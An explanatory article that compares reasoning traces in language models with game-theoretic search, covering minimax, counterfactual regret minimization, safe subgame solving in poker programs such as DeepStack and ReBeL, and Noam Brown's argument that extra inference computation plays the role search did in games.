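# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning in language models amounts to game-theoretic search

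## Games, equilibria and reasoning traces

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make that text longer and more useful, and these "reasoning models" may write tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before they reply. Game-theoretic search is an older way of computing before acting. A chess or poker program works through what each side could do next, assigns values to the outcomes and uses those values to choose its move. For some games and some methods, there is also a proven limit on how much any opponent can win from the program. Chain-of-thought reasoning and game-theoretic search are alike in that more computation tends to produce better decisions. Researchers disagree about whether the similarity goes further, which matters for whether proofs about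 game-playing programs could ever apply to a language model that reasons in prose.

### A game and its tree

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to zero. Chess is such a game if a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. The possible sequences of moves form a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each leaf is a position where the game ends or the calculation stops. A ply is one move by one player, and a position's depth is the number of plies between it and the root.

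In one two-move game, the first player chooses A or B, then the second player sees that choice and chooses L or R. The number at each leaf of the game tree is what the first player wins.

```
first player to move
├── A   (at a glance: +2)
│   ├── L   +1
│   └── R   +3
└── B   (at a glance: +4)
    ├── L   +5
    └── R   −1
```

The scores in brackets are quick judgements of the position after one move, such as a count of the pieces left on a chessboard. A player who stopped there would choose B. Minimax value backup starts from the leaves instead. After A, the second player minimises the value by answering L, so A is worth +1. After B, the second player answers R, so B is worth −1. The first player chooses A because its value is larger, which makes the root worth +1. In a deeper tree, minimax works up to the root in the same way, taking the minimum wherever the opponent moves and the maximum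 wherever the first player does. No program can search chess to the end, so chess programs cut the tree off at some depth and back up estimates from there. In both cases, B's bracketed score doesn't affect the choice once the tree includes positions below B.

### Hidden information

If the second player must instead answer without seeing the first player's choice, the tree and the payoffs stay the same, but the second player cannot tell the position after A from the position after B. Those two positions form an information set, which *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) defines as a set of histories that a player cannot distinguish, given its private information and everything public. In poker, an information set contains every deal that fits the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. A player needs one plan for the whole set, so the second player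 can no longer use "L after A, R after B", which was its best plan in the open game.

The first player can benefit from this by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. If it always made the same move, the opponent would learn to expect it and would answer A with L, holding the first player to 1, or B with R, holding it to −1. Suppose instead that the first player chooses A three times in four and B once in four. Against L this earns ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 on average, and against R it earns ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2. The second player can do no better than to choose L and R with equal probability, which holds the first player to an average of 2 whatever it does.

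A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The two mixtures above form one. Against an opponent who mixes L and R equally, A and B are worth the same, so a player who looked only for the most valuable action would have no reason to prefer a three-to-one ratio over any other. That ratio is right only because the opponent could gain by changing strategy if it were different. Backing up a single value for each move, as in chess, therefore cannot recover the ratio.

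Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. For a strategy σ₁ of the first player, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as

exploitability(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂

where b₂(σ₁) is the payoff that the second player gets from a best response to σ₁, and v₂ is the second player's payoff in equilibrium. In the small game v₂ is −2. A first player who always chooses A, the correct move when the choice was visible, faces a best response that pays the second player −1, so its exploitability is −1 − (−2) = 1. Always choosing B has an exploitability of 3, and the three-to-one mixture has an exploitability of 0.

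*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, calculates the exploitability of a pair of strategies by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, then dividing this sum, called NashConv, by two. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same play, depending on whether they divide the sum. In small games, a computer can calculate both quantities exactly. For Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 information sets, *StratFormer* (2026) runs counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard iterative algorithm for approximating equilibria, for a million rounds, which brings exploitability below one millionth.

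### Why equilibrium play carries a guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Suppose the first player earns v in some equilibrium, so the second earns −v. If the first player keeps its equilibrium strategy, the second cannot gain by switching, by the definition of equilibrium, so it earns at most −v with any other strategy. Since the payoffs sum to zero, the first player then earns at least v. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in full and has computed a best response to it. In two-player poker, players alternate seats, so the average value is zero and an equilibrium player does not lose in expectation.

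*Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single algorithm for chess, Go and poker, calls this "perfect defence". It also notes that if each player in these games takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. A player therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. The drawback is that an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a weak opponent, though it may profit from the opponent's mistakes.

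The second step of the argument fails outside two-player zero-sum games. With three players, one opponent can switch strategies in a way that loses money for both itself and the first player, while the third player gains. Equilibria also become harder to compute. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) explains that algorithms can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, but that the problem is PPAD-hard with more players or payoffs that are not zero-sum, which puts it among problems with no known efficient algorithm. Any claim that a reasoning model has a game-solving guarantee is therefore limited from the start to two-player zero-sum games.

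### How reasoning traces grew long

A reasoning trace is the text of a chain of thought. Models could produce short traces on request before anyone trained them to do it well. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model whose chain of thought the company had improved by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts problems, a reward scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the method took hold partly because a program can automatically check the outcome of many reasoning tasks.

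OpenAI's announcement does not set out the algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A rule gave each answer a reward for being correct and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training then compared each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

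If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the whole text of a correct answer, including the reasoning, more likely and the whole text of a wrong answer less likely. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its answers grew steadily longer. Some of that growth depended on the token limit, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised it from 32,768 to 65,536.

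This reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. A trace that worked through every case and a trace that repaired a lucky guess receive the same reward if both end on the right number. A mathematics problem also has no opponent who adapts. Training of this kind might still produce something like game search, but the reward does not require it.

Later models extend this method. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in separate domains, then taught a single model to match their word probabilities on text it had written itself. When the model uses tools, it keeps its earlier reasoning throughout the conversation, so a trace can build up over a long task. Users can also adjust how much the model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks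 when its effort is set to 25, and 76.3% when it is set to 100 and writes about two and a half times as much. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI and earlier built poker programs, says in *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture, that o1 thinks for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. He adds that software built around current models keeps them working for days or weeks.

Outsiders seldom see the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI and Google offer summaries instead of the raw tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, a separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning, no setting returns the original, and the newer models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it hid the raw text because it wanted to monitor a chain of thought that it had not trained to look acceptable, and did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited competitive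 advantage. Its open-weight gpt-oss models do expose the raw text, as described in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

This limits research on the question considerably. To reconstruct a search tree, researchers need the rejected moves and the replies that the model considered for only a line, and a summary is likely to drop these. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, ran a board-game tournament among 27 models but could analyse the traces of only 14, because the proprietary models returned summaries. Findings about traces therefore come mostly from open-weight models, and it is partly a guess whether they apply to the strongest closed ones.

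### Four things a trace might be doing

"The model is searching" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Four operations are worth separating, each with a sign that an observer could look for, though a single trace may mix them.

Tree expansion with value backup is the minimax procedure carried out in words. The model lists candidate moves and the opponent's replies, evaluates the resulting positions and chooses a move based on those evaluations. A written tree is easy to observe but proves little, because a model could write "B, then R, and I lose a point" and still choose B. If the model is using the tree, its chosen move should change when the value of a deep position changes. Chen and colleagues test for this in two ways. They check whether a formula that backs up values through the whole written tree predicts the model's moves better than a "myopic"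 formula that scores only the positions one ply ahead. They also delete the deeper passages from a trace and have the model choose again.

Opponent modelling means forming a belief about how a particular opponent plays and acting on it. Minimax needs no such belief because it assumes the most damaging reply. If the first player in the hidden version of the small game learns that this second player answers L 80% of the time, choosing B earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 on average, more than the equilibrium value of 2. *StratFormer* warns that a best response to a mistaken model can be highly exploitable, and here B loses a point if the information is wrong and the opponent answers R. Evidence of opponent modelling would be a shift in play towards the best response when the evidence about the opponent changes and the position does not. Remarks in the trace about what the opponent will probably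 do are not enough.

Subgame re-solving means recomputing the strategy for the rest of a game from the point play has reached. In hidden-information games, the opponent cannot see the player's cards, so the opponent's best reply depends on all the hands the player might hold. A program that re-solves must therefore work out what it would do with cards it does not have. It starts from a range for each side, which is a probability distribution over the hidden cards that side may hold given its play so far, and produces action probabilities for every hand in its own range. A trace that does this should contain such ranges, or at least reasoning that amounts to them. Experimenters can also look for signs of re-solving without access to the trace, by putting the model in the same public situation many times with different private cards. If the model is re-solving, its answers should fit together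 into one strategy, with bluffs and strong hands in proportions that leave the opponent little to exploit.

Self-refinement means drafting an answer, criticising it and revising it, without systematically considering the opponent's alternatives. DeepSeek noticed a sudden increase in the word "wait" during R1-Zero's training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's traces, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent marks of reconsideration. These words alone are weak evidence of self-refinement, because a tree search written out in prose would also need such words when it switched branches. The range of opponent replies in the trace is more informative. In self-refinement, an answer tends to appear early, later text returns to it, and the opponent's replies appear only where they serve as objections. The sign of self-refinement is a trace in which a favoured move is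 checked several times but a strong reply by the opponent never appears.

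## How subgame solving works and where its guarantee comes from

Poker programs that re-solve subgames can change their strategy during a hand and still keep a proven limit on what an opponent can win. The proof depends on a few quantities that the program carries from one decision to the next, so a reasoning trace would need some equivalent of them to provide the same guarantee. Most of these programs solve their subgames with CFR, which researchers first developed to solve whole games.

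### Counterfactual regret minimization

In CFR, a program plays against itself many times and adjusts both players' strategies after each round. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, built the algorithm on the idea of regret. An action's regret is the extra amount that a player would have earned so far by always choosing that action, with the opponent's play unchanged. Each round has four steps:

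1. Work out what every action would earn against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Subtract what the player's current mixture earns, and add the difference to the action's running regret.
3. Set the next strategy by regret matching, which ignores negative regrets and chooses each remaining action in proportion to its regret. If no regret is positive, all actions get equal probability.
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, which is the algorithm's eventual output.

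Suppose both players start with equal mixtures in the hidden version of the small game above. The second player loses 3 on average with L and 1 with R, compared with 2 for the mixture, so its regrets are −1 for L and +1 for R. In the second round it always plays R. Against R, the first player earns 3 with A and −1 with B, so its regret for A rises and it switches to playing only A. But L is the better reply to A, so the second player's regret for L starts to climb, and after a few more rounds it starts playing L. The current strategies keep swinging like this while their averages approach the equilibrium.

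In a game with many decisions, CFR keeps separate regrets at every information set. It weights each by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play there if the player itself did everything to reach it. This "what if" weighting gives the algorithm its name. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so the program can reduce each one independently. They also proved a bound on the average regret per round:

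average regret ≤ Δ × n × √a / √T

Here Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, n is the number of the player's information sets, a is the largest number of actions at any of them, and T is the number of rounds. If both players' average regrets are below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from its average strategy. In the small game Δ is 6, n is 1 and a is 2, so after 10,000 rounds the average regret is at most 0.085 and the possible gain is at most 0.17. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Actual runs can do much better than this worst case, as the million-round run on Leduc Hold'em did.

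CFR is hard to apply to large games because it stores a regret for every action at every information set. Zinkevich and colleagues shrank two-player limit hold'em from about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states to 1.65 × 10¹² by grouping similar hands. Running two billion rounds of CFR on the smaller game took almost 14 days on four processors. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A program cannot solve all of them in advance, so it would help to solve only the part of the game that play has reached.

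### Why a subgame has no solution of its own

In chess, a subgame can easily be solved on its own, because the best continuation depends only on the position on the board. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show why this fails when information is hidden. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only one player, the holder, sees it. The holder can either sell the coin or play. Selling earns the holder $0.50 on average if the coin landed Heads and loses $0.50 on average if it landed Tails. If the holder plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess costs the holder $1, and a wrong one earns the holder $1. The guesser may also forfeit, which gives the holder $1.

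The subgame begins when the holder chooses to play. If the guesser picks Heads with probability q and never forfeits, playing is worth 1 − 2q to a holder with Heads and 2q − 1 to a holder with Tails. A holder who sells whenever selling is worth more averages

½ × max(0.50, 1 − 2q) + ½ × max(−0.50, 2q − 1)

This is $0.75 if the guesser always picks Heads, and $0.25 if it always picks Tails or splits its guesses evenly. At q = ¼ it is zero. The guesser can't do better, because the holder can average zero by always selling.

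If the sale values are swapped, so that selling Heads loses $0.50 and selling Tails earns $0.50, the guesser's best q becomes ¾. The rules and payoffs after "play" are the same as before, but the right mixture has changed because it depends on what the opponent could have earned by selling instead. A program that searched only the subgame, however deeply, could not determine which of the two games it was in.

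### Blueprints and unsafe solving

Programs for large games therefore start with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. Developers usually create it by solving a simplified version with fewer distinct hands and bet sizes. Once play reaches a particular part of the game, subgame solving models that part in more detail and replaces the blueprint's strategy there.

Brown and Sandholm give Coin Toss a deliberately poor blueprint. The holder plays three-quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. The guesser picks Heads half the time, picks Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the remaining quarter. Against this guesser, the holder expects to earn $0 by playing Heads and $0.50 by playing Tails. The holder does best by selling Heads and playing Tails, for an expected $0.50 either way. Since the equilibrium value is zero, the guesser's blueprint has an exploitability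 of $0.50.

The most obvious way to improve it is to assume that the holder followed the blueprint up to this point. By Bayes' rule, a coin that the holder plays is then Heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the guesser's best reply is to pick Heads every time. A holder who expects this will sell Heads and play only Tails, for an average of $0.75. The guesser calculated correctly but is now more exploitable. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving because it relies on a fixed belief about past play, which the opponent can make false by playing differently.

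### Gadget games and the safety theorem

A subgame solution is safe if it makes the overall strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gave the first method with this guarantee. It adds a choice for the opponent at the entrance to the subgame, creating a larger game called a gadget game. For each hand it might hold, the opponent either enters the subgame or opts out and receives what it could have got with that hand by playing a best response to the blueprint.

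In Coin Toss, the holder can opt out for $0 with Heads or $0.50 with Tails. A guesser who always picked Heads would now do badly, because the holder would opt out with Heads and enter with Tails to win $1. If the guesser picks Heads with probability q and Tails otherwise, the holder's expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2q with Heads and 2q − 1 with Tails. The holder has no reason to enter if these are at most $0 and $0.50 respectively, which is true for any q from ½ to ¾. The original blueprint also keeps the holder's payoffs within these limits, even though it sometimes forfeits.

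This construction, the resolving gadget game, requires only that none of the opponent's hands does better than before. A later version, the max-margin gadget game, maximizes the smallest improvement across those hands. In Coin Toss, the improvement is 2q − 1 against Heads and 1.5 − 2q against Tails. The smaller of the two is largest at q = ⅝, where both are $0.25.

| Guesser's strategy after "play" | Probability of guessing Heads | Exploitability |
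|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | ½ (and forfeits ¼ of the time) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Resolving gadget | ½ to ¾, or the blueprint | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Max-margin gadget | ⅝ | $0.375 |
| Equilibrium | ¼ | $0 |

Neither gadget reaches the equilibrium, because both defend against a holder who plays Heads even though selling it earns more. Brown and Sandholm's own method, reach subgame solving, makes use of that difference. Against the blueprint, a holder who plays Heads instead of selling loses $0.50, which they call a gift. The guesser can let the value of playing Heads rise by the amount of the gift without making it better than selling. This raises the opt-out payment for Heads to $0.50, which permits q = ¼. If several subgames could use the same gift, the program must divide it among them, or the holder might profit from the combined increases.

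The proof of safety uses the opponent's counterfactual values. A hand's counterfactual value is what the opponent would earn if it held that hand and deliberately played to reach the subgame. Burch and colleagues proved that if a new subgame strategy raises none of these values when the opponent best-responds to it, then the opponent's best response to the whole strategy earns no more than before. This is because the strategy outside the subgame is unchanged, and the opponent does no better than before by entering the subgame.

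The resolving gadget enforces this condition. In its equilibrium, the opponent earns at least the opt-out payment because it can always opt out, and no more than that because the program can always return to the blueprint. Entering the subgame is therefore worth no more to the opponent than it was under the blueprint, whichever hand the opponent holds.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the opponent has played. It does, however, have several other conditions:

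- The game has two players and zero-sum payoffs, and both players remember everything they have seen and done.
- The subgame contains every state that either player could confuse with a state already in it. In poker, that means every deal that fits the public cards and bets.
- The program knows how likely its own past strategy was to bring each of its possible hands to this point.
- The opt-out payments are the true best-response values against the blueprint.
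- The program solves the gadget game to equilibrium. If it stops early, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the remaining error.

The guarantee is also relative to the blueprint, so the resolving gadget can return a bad blueprint unchanged, as it may in Coin Toss. Burch and colleagues wanted the gadget partly to save memory, since a program could discard a subgame strategy and later reconstruct an equally good one from the stored values.

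### How much safety costs

Brown and Sandholm measured these methods in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em that end after the second betting round (the flop) or the third (the turn), which are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The blueprints sorted the hands in the last round into a limited number of groups, and subgame solving then treated every hand separately. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizeable.

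| Method | Small flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 30.1 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 29.9 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimated values | 9.6 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

Unsafe solving beat every method with a full guarantee in eight of the nine settings that Brown and Sandholm tried. In the ninth, the large flop game with 30,000 groups, it made a fairly good blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. The other eight results give little reason to expect this.

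The method in the last row of the table gives up part of the guarantee. It gives the opponent an estimated payoff, based on what the opponent would win if both sides played well, instead of what it could win against the blueprint. The result can be worse than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved that the max-margin version's exploitability is at most the lowest achievable by changing only play in the subgames, plus twice the largest error in the estimates. Good estimates are easier to obtain than good strategies. In one test, a simplified game 0.02% of the full size put the second player's equilibrium winnings at 35 mbb/hand, close to the true figure of 37, but strategies from the same game lost 112 and 21 mbb/hand to their best responses.

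A program can also repeat the process as the hand goes on, which is called nested subgame solving. This is especially useful when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint does not include. Older programs treated such a bet as the nearest one in the blueprint, for example treating $101 as $100. Brown and Sandholm instead added the actual bet to the game and solved for a reply. They tested this by removing bets of three-quarters of the pot from one player's model while letting the other player make them. With the older approach, the first player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand, about twice what a player loses by always folding. Nested solving with reach max-margin reduced it to 119. Libratus, which beat four top professionals in January 2017, used nested solving from the third betting round onwards.

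### Depth limits and learned values

Early in a hand, even the subgame is too large to solve to the end. Cutting the tree off and scoring the positions there, as chess programs do, has the same problem as in the small game, where single values could not recover the right mixture. The value of a hidden action depends on how often the player takes it. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes for scissors, where the equilibrium mixture is 40:40:20 but all three actions are worth zero.

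The poker program DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) handles this by making the value at the cut-off depend on both players' ranges. A neural network takes in the pot, the public cards and the two ranges, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. The ranges at the cut-off change as CFR adjusts the strategies above it, so DeepStack runs the network again on every iteration. The developers trained the network on millions of random poker situations they had already solved.

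DeepStack re-solves at every decision and has no blueprint for the whole game. After each decision, it keeps only its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values. When it acts, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and stores the opponent values for the action it chose. When a public card appears, it removes hands that are now impossible from its range and uses the opponent values it computed for that card. When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither the range nor the values. It therefore does not need to infer the opponent's cards from their bets, although it uses a rough estimate of the opponent's range to speed up some calculations.

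If the network's errors are below ε and each re-solve runs T rounds of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. This theorem covers a program that considers every legal bet. The DeepStack that actually played considered only a few sizes, which reduced each subgame from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷ and made it solvable in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut voids the theorem.

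The evidence for DeepStack as it played is therefore empirical. In 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, it won 492 mbb/hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Winning does not establish low exploitability, however. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player cannot be exploited, yet only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock. The developers therefore also used local best response, a program that is given its target's action probabilities and searches for profitable replies. It won at least 3,300 mbb/hand from three earlier poker programs but lost more than 350 to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the older programs' flaws, though a more thorough attacker might have found others.

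ReBeL, the program in Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper, learns its value function by playing against itself. The researchers first rewrite the hidden-information game as one with no hidden information. Suppose each player holds one card from a deck of 52 and may fold, call or raise. In the rewritten game, neither player looks at its card. Each announces how likely it would be to take each action with every possible card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action accordingly. Both players can then work out the same probabilities for the hidden cards. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. These positions have well-defined values in a two-player zero-sum game, so a network can learn them much as it would for chess positions.

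ReBeL plays without a gadget. It stops CFR at a random round, assumes that both players are using the strategies from that round, and acts on them. Any one of these strategies may be far from equilibrium, but their average is approximately an equilibrium if the value network is accurate. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 mbb/hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. The researchers could bound its exploitability directly in four small versions of Liar's Dice, where the bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.024 per game.

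According to Brown and colleagues, no competitive program before ReBeL had relied entirely on safe search, because the extra constraints hurt performance. The theorems cover idealised versions of these programs, but the versions that beat professionals used shortcuts. The best-known successes of subgame solving are therefore weaker evidence for the guarantee than they may appear.

### Solving with only part of what is possible

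Standard safe solving has to consider every state that the public information allows. In two-player hold'em that means at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands, which is manageable. In dark chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, a single information set may contain 10⁷ positions. Adding the positions that the opponent might consider possible in each of those can bring the total to 10¹⁴.

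*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) makes the problem smaller by keeping the player's strategy fixed except in states consistent with what the player has seen. This can destroy safety. In the paper's counterexample, one player privately sees a number from 1 to N, then both players choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins if the choices match. The blueprint chooses heads slightly more than half the time, whatever the number. At any one number, the solver can offset this bias only by choosing tails, because it treats its play at the other N − 1 numbers as fixed. It does this at every number, so it always chooses tails and the opponent can win every time. A language model that thought carefully about its own hand, but never about what it would do with other hands, could make the same mistake.

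Zhang and Sandholm found three ways to recover some protection. The program can add each solution to its blueprint permanently and use it only in later games. It can restrict re-solving to a carefully chosen set of situations. If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, it can instead re-solve everywhere and obtain a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit, though other strategies might. The danger rarely appeared in their tests, where exploitability fell in nine of ten games and rose, from 0.0013 to 0.0098, only in one built to resemble the counterexample.

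### Choosing among safe solutions

Even a correctly built gadget game can have several solutions that are equally good inside it but not in the full game. In Coin Toss, any q from ½ to ¾ solves the resolving gadget, but in the full game q = ½ costs the guesser $0.25 and q = ¾ costs $0.50. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, January 2026) showed that this happens in general and that the differences can be large. If the opponent always opts out with some hand, the gadget game doesn't reward the solver for playing better against that hand, but a real opponent may bring it into the subgame.

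They fix this by forcing the opponent to enter the subgame at least occasionally with every hand, then choosing the solution that remains as this forced probability shrinks towards zero. They can weight these probabilities by how often the blueprint reaches the subgame with each hand. They tested this on small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc Hold'em and Liar's Dice, using 25 partly trained blueprints and 20 random ones for each game. The refined solutions were never worse than ordinary ones and in some cases cut exploitability by more than half. With weights from the blueprint, the resolving gadget performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept its guarantee.

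The weights do not always help. In Coin Toss, the holder's blueprint plays Heads more often than Tails, so the weights push the guesser towards Heads, as unsafe solving did. The gadget stops this shift at q = ¾, where the guesser's exploitability is $0.50, the same as the blueprint's. The paper also shows that, contrary to a common belief, max-margin gadgets are not always at least as good as resolving ones. In Coin Toss, max-margin requires q = ⅝, which rules out the better even split.

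Researchers have since brought these methods closer to the training that produces reasoning models. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, August 2026) replaces CFR with policy-gradient learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A neural network continues to train on simulated play from the current subgame, while a small temporary network chooses whether the opponent enters the subgame or opts out. In Battleship, the network with this extra training won more than 80% of games against an opponent without it.

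The same paper proves a bound for learning with a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength η, the exploitability after learning is at most ε + M√(4ε/η), where M measures the size of the payoffs. The bound doesn't require a gadget, but it is guaranteed only when the learning covers the whole game. If the program uses the penalty in a single subgame and assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint until then, exploitability in the full game can exceed the bound.

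### What the method takes in and gives out

*Student of Games* explains that safe re-solving needs only a player's range and the opponent's counterfactual values, not the whole earlier strategy. On the flop in hold'em, with three public cards showing, each is a list of 1,176 numbers, one for every pair of unseen cards.

The method takes in:

- the rules of the game and everything public so far, such as the board, the pot and the bets;
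- the player's own range, calculated from the strategy it has actually been using;
- the opponent's alternative values, meaning what each of its possible hands could earn without the new subgame strategy;
- if the search stops before the end of the game, a way to value every hand at the cut-off for any pair of ranges.

It gives out:

- a mixed strategy for every hand in the player's range, including all the hands it does not hold;
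- an updated range and updated opponent values, ready for the next decision.

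## The case that long reasoning is a form of search

Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus and o1, argues that reasoning does for language models what search did for poker and Go programs. Other researchers have made a more literal case by training language models to write out a tree search and choose a move from it.

### Brown's argument from games

In 2015, Brown and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands of poker. Their program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands. In *Strategic Games*, a Stanford CS25 lecture from before the first reasoning models, Brown recalls that his programs of that period sometimes trained for two months on thousands of processors, then acted almost instantly from what amounted to a lookup table. The professionals stopped to think, sometimes for minutes when a decision was hard, and he wanted to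 know how much a program would gain by doing the same.

Brown measured the effect of search in a medium-sized poker game. Making the precomputed strategy about 100 times larger roughly halved its exploitability, while adding search cut it by a factor of about seven. Extrapolating from the effect of size, he estimated that a strategy without search would have to be about 100,000 times larger to do as well. Libratus, which searched during play, won its 2017 match by 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands and beat each of the four professionals individually. Claudico and Libratus were different programs in different matches, so the medium-sized game is better evidence of search's contribution.

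Brown finds the same pattern in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising lines of play, evaluates the position at the end of each and averages the results back up the tree. The full program has an Elo rating of about 5,200, on a scale where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 75%. Without search during play, the same network drops to about 3,000, below the roughly 3,600 that Brown takes as the threshold for superhuman play. By his rule of thumb, gaining 120 points requires doubling either the search or the model size and training. Closing a gap of 2,000 points without search would therefore take about 17 doublings of model size and training, again a factor of roughly 100,000.

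Language models at the time had no equivalent. Brown, then at Meta's research lab, said in Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* that developers were spending ever more on training while the cost of producing an answer stayed fixed. The methods that had worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, and he thought a general way to use extra computation would bring huge gains.

In his 2026 lecture, Brown presents reasoning models as that general way. He first considers majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and its most common answer is chosen. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain levelled off before 100 samples. He then turns to o1 and to R1-Zero, whose accuracy and answer length rose together during training. In Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, a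 2024 interview with three members of the o1 team, he calls the method general because o1 can think for longer in many domains, whereas Monte Carlo tree search works in Go but fails in poker.

Brown drew the parallel between AlphaGo and language models most fully in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then gained strength from tree search during play, and Brown compared reasoning models to this second stage. The third stage, learning from games against itself, had no counterpart in language models at the time. He doubted that self-play would carry over easily, because it leads to an unbeatable strategy only in two-player zero-sum games.

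### The same benefit or the same mechanism

These statements mean that reasoning and game search bring the same benefit, not that they work the same way. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Brown says that by search he broadly means "the ability to scale the amount of computation to get better performance", and that chain of thought does "something similar to search" because it lets a model use extra computation. When someone asked whether a search procedure learned inside a transformer would count, he declined to elaborate, since nobody yet had a general method. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, he describes thinking for longer as a form of next-token prediction and one of several ways to use more computation.

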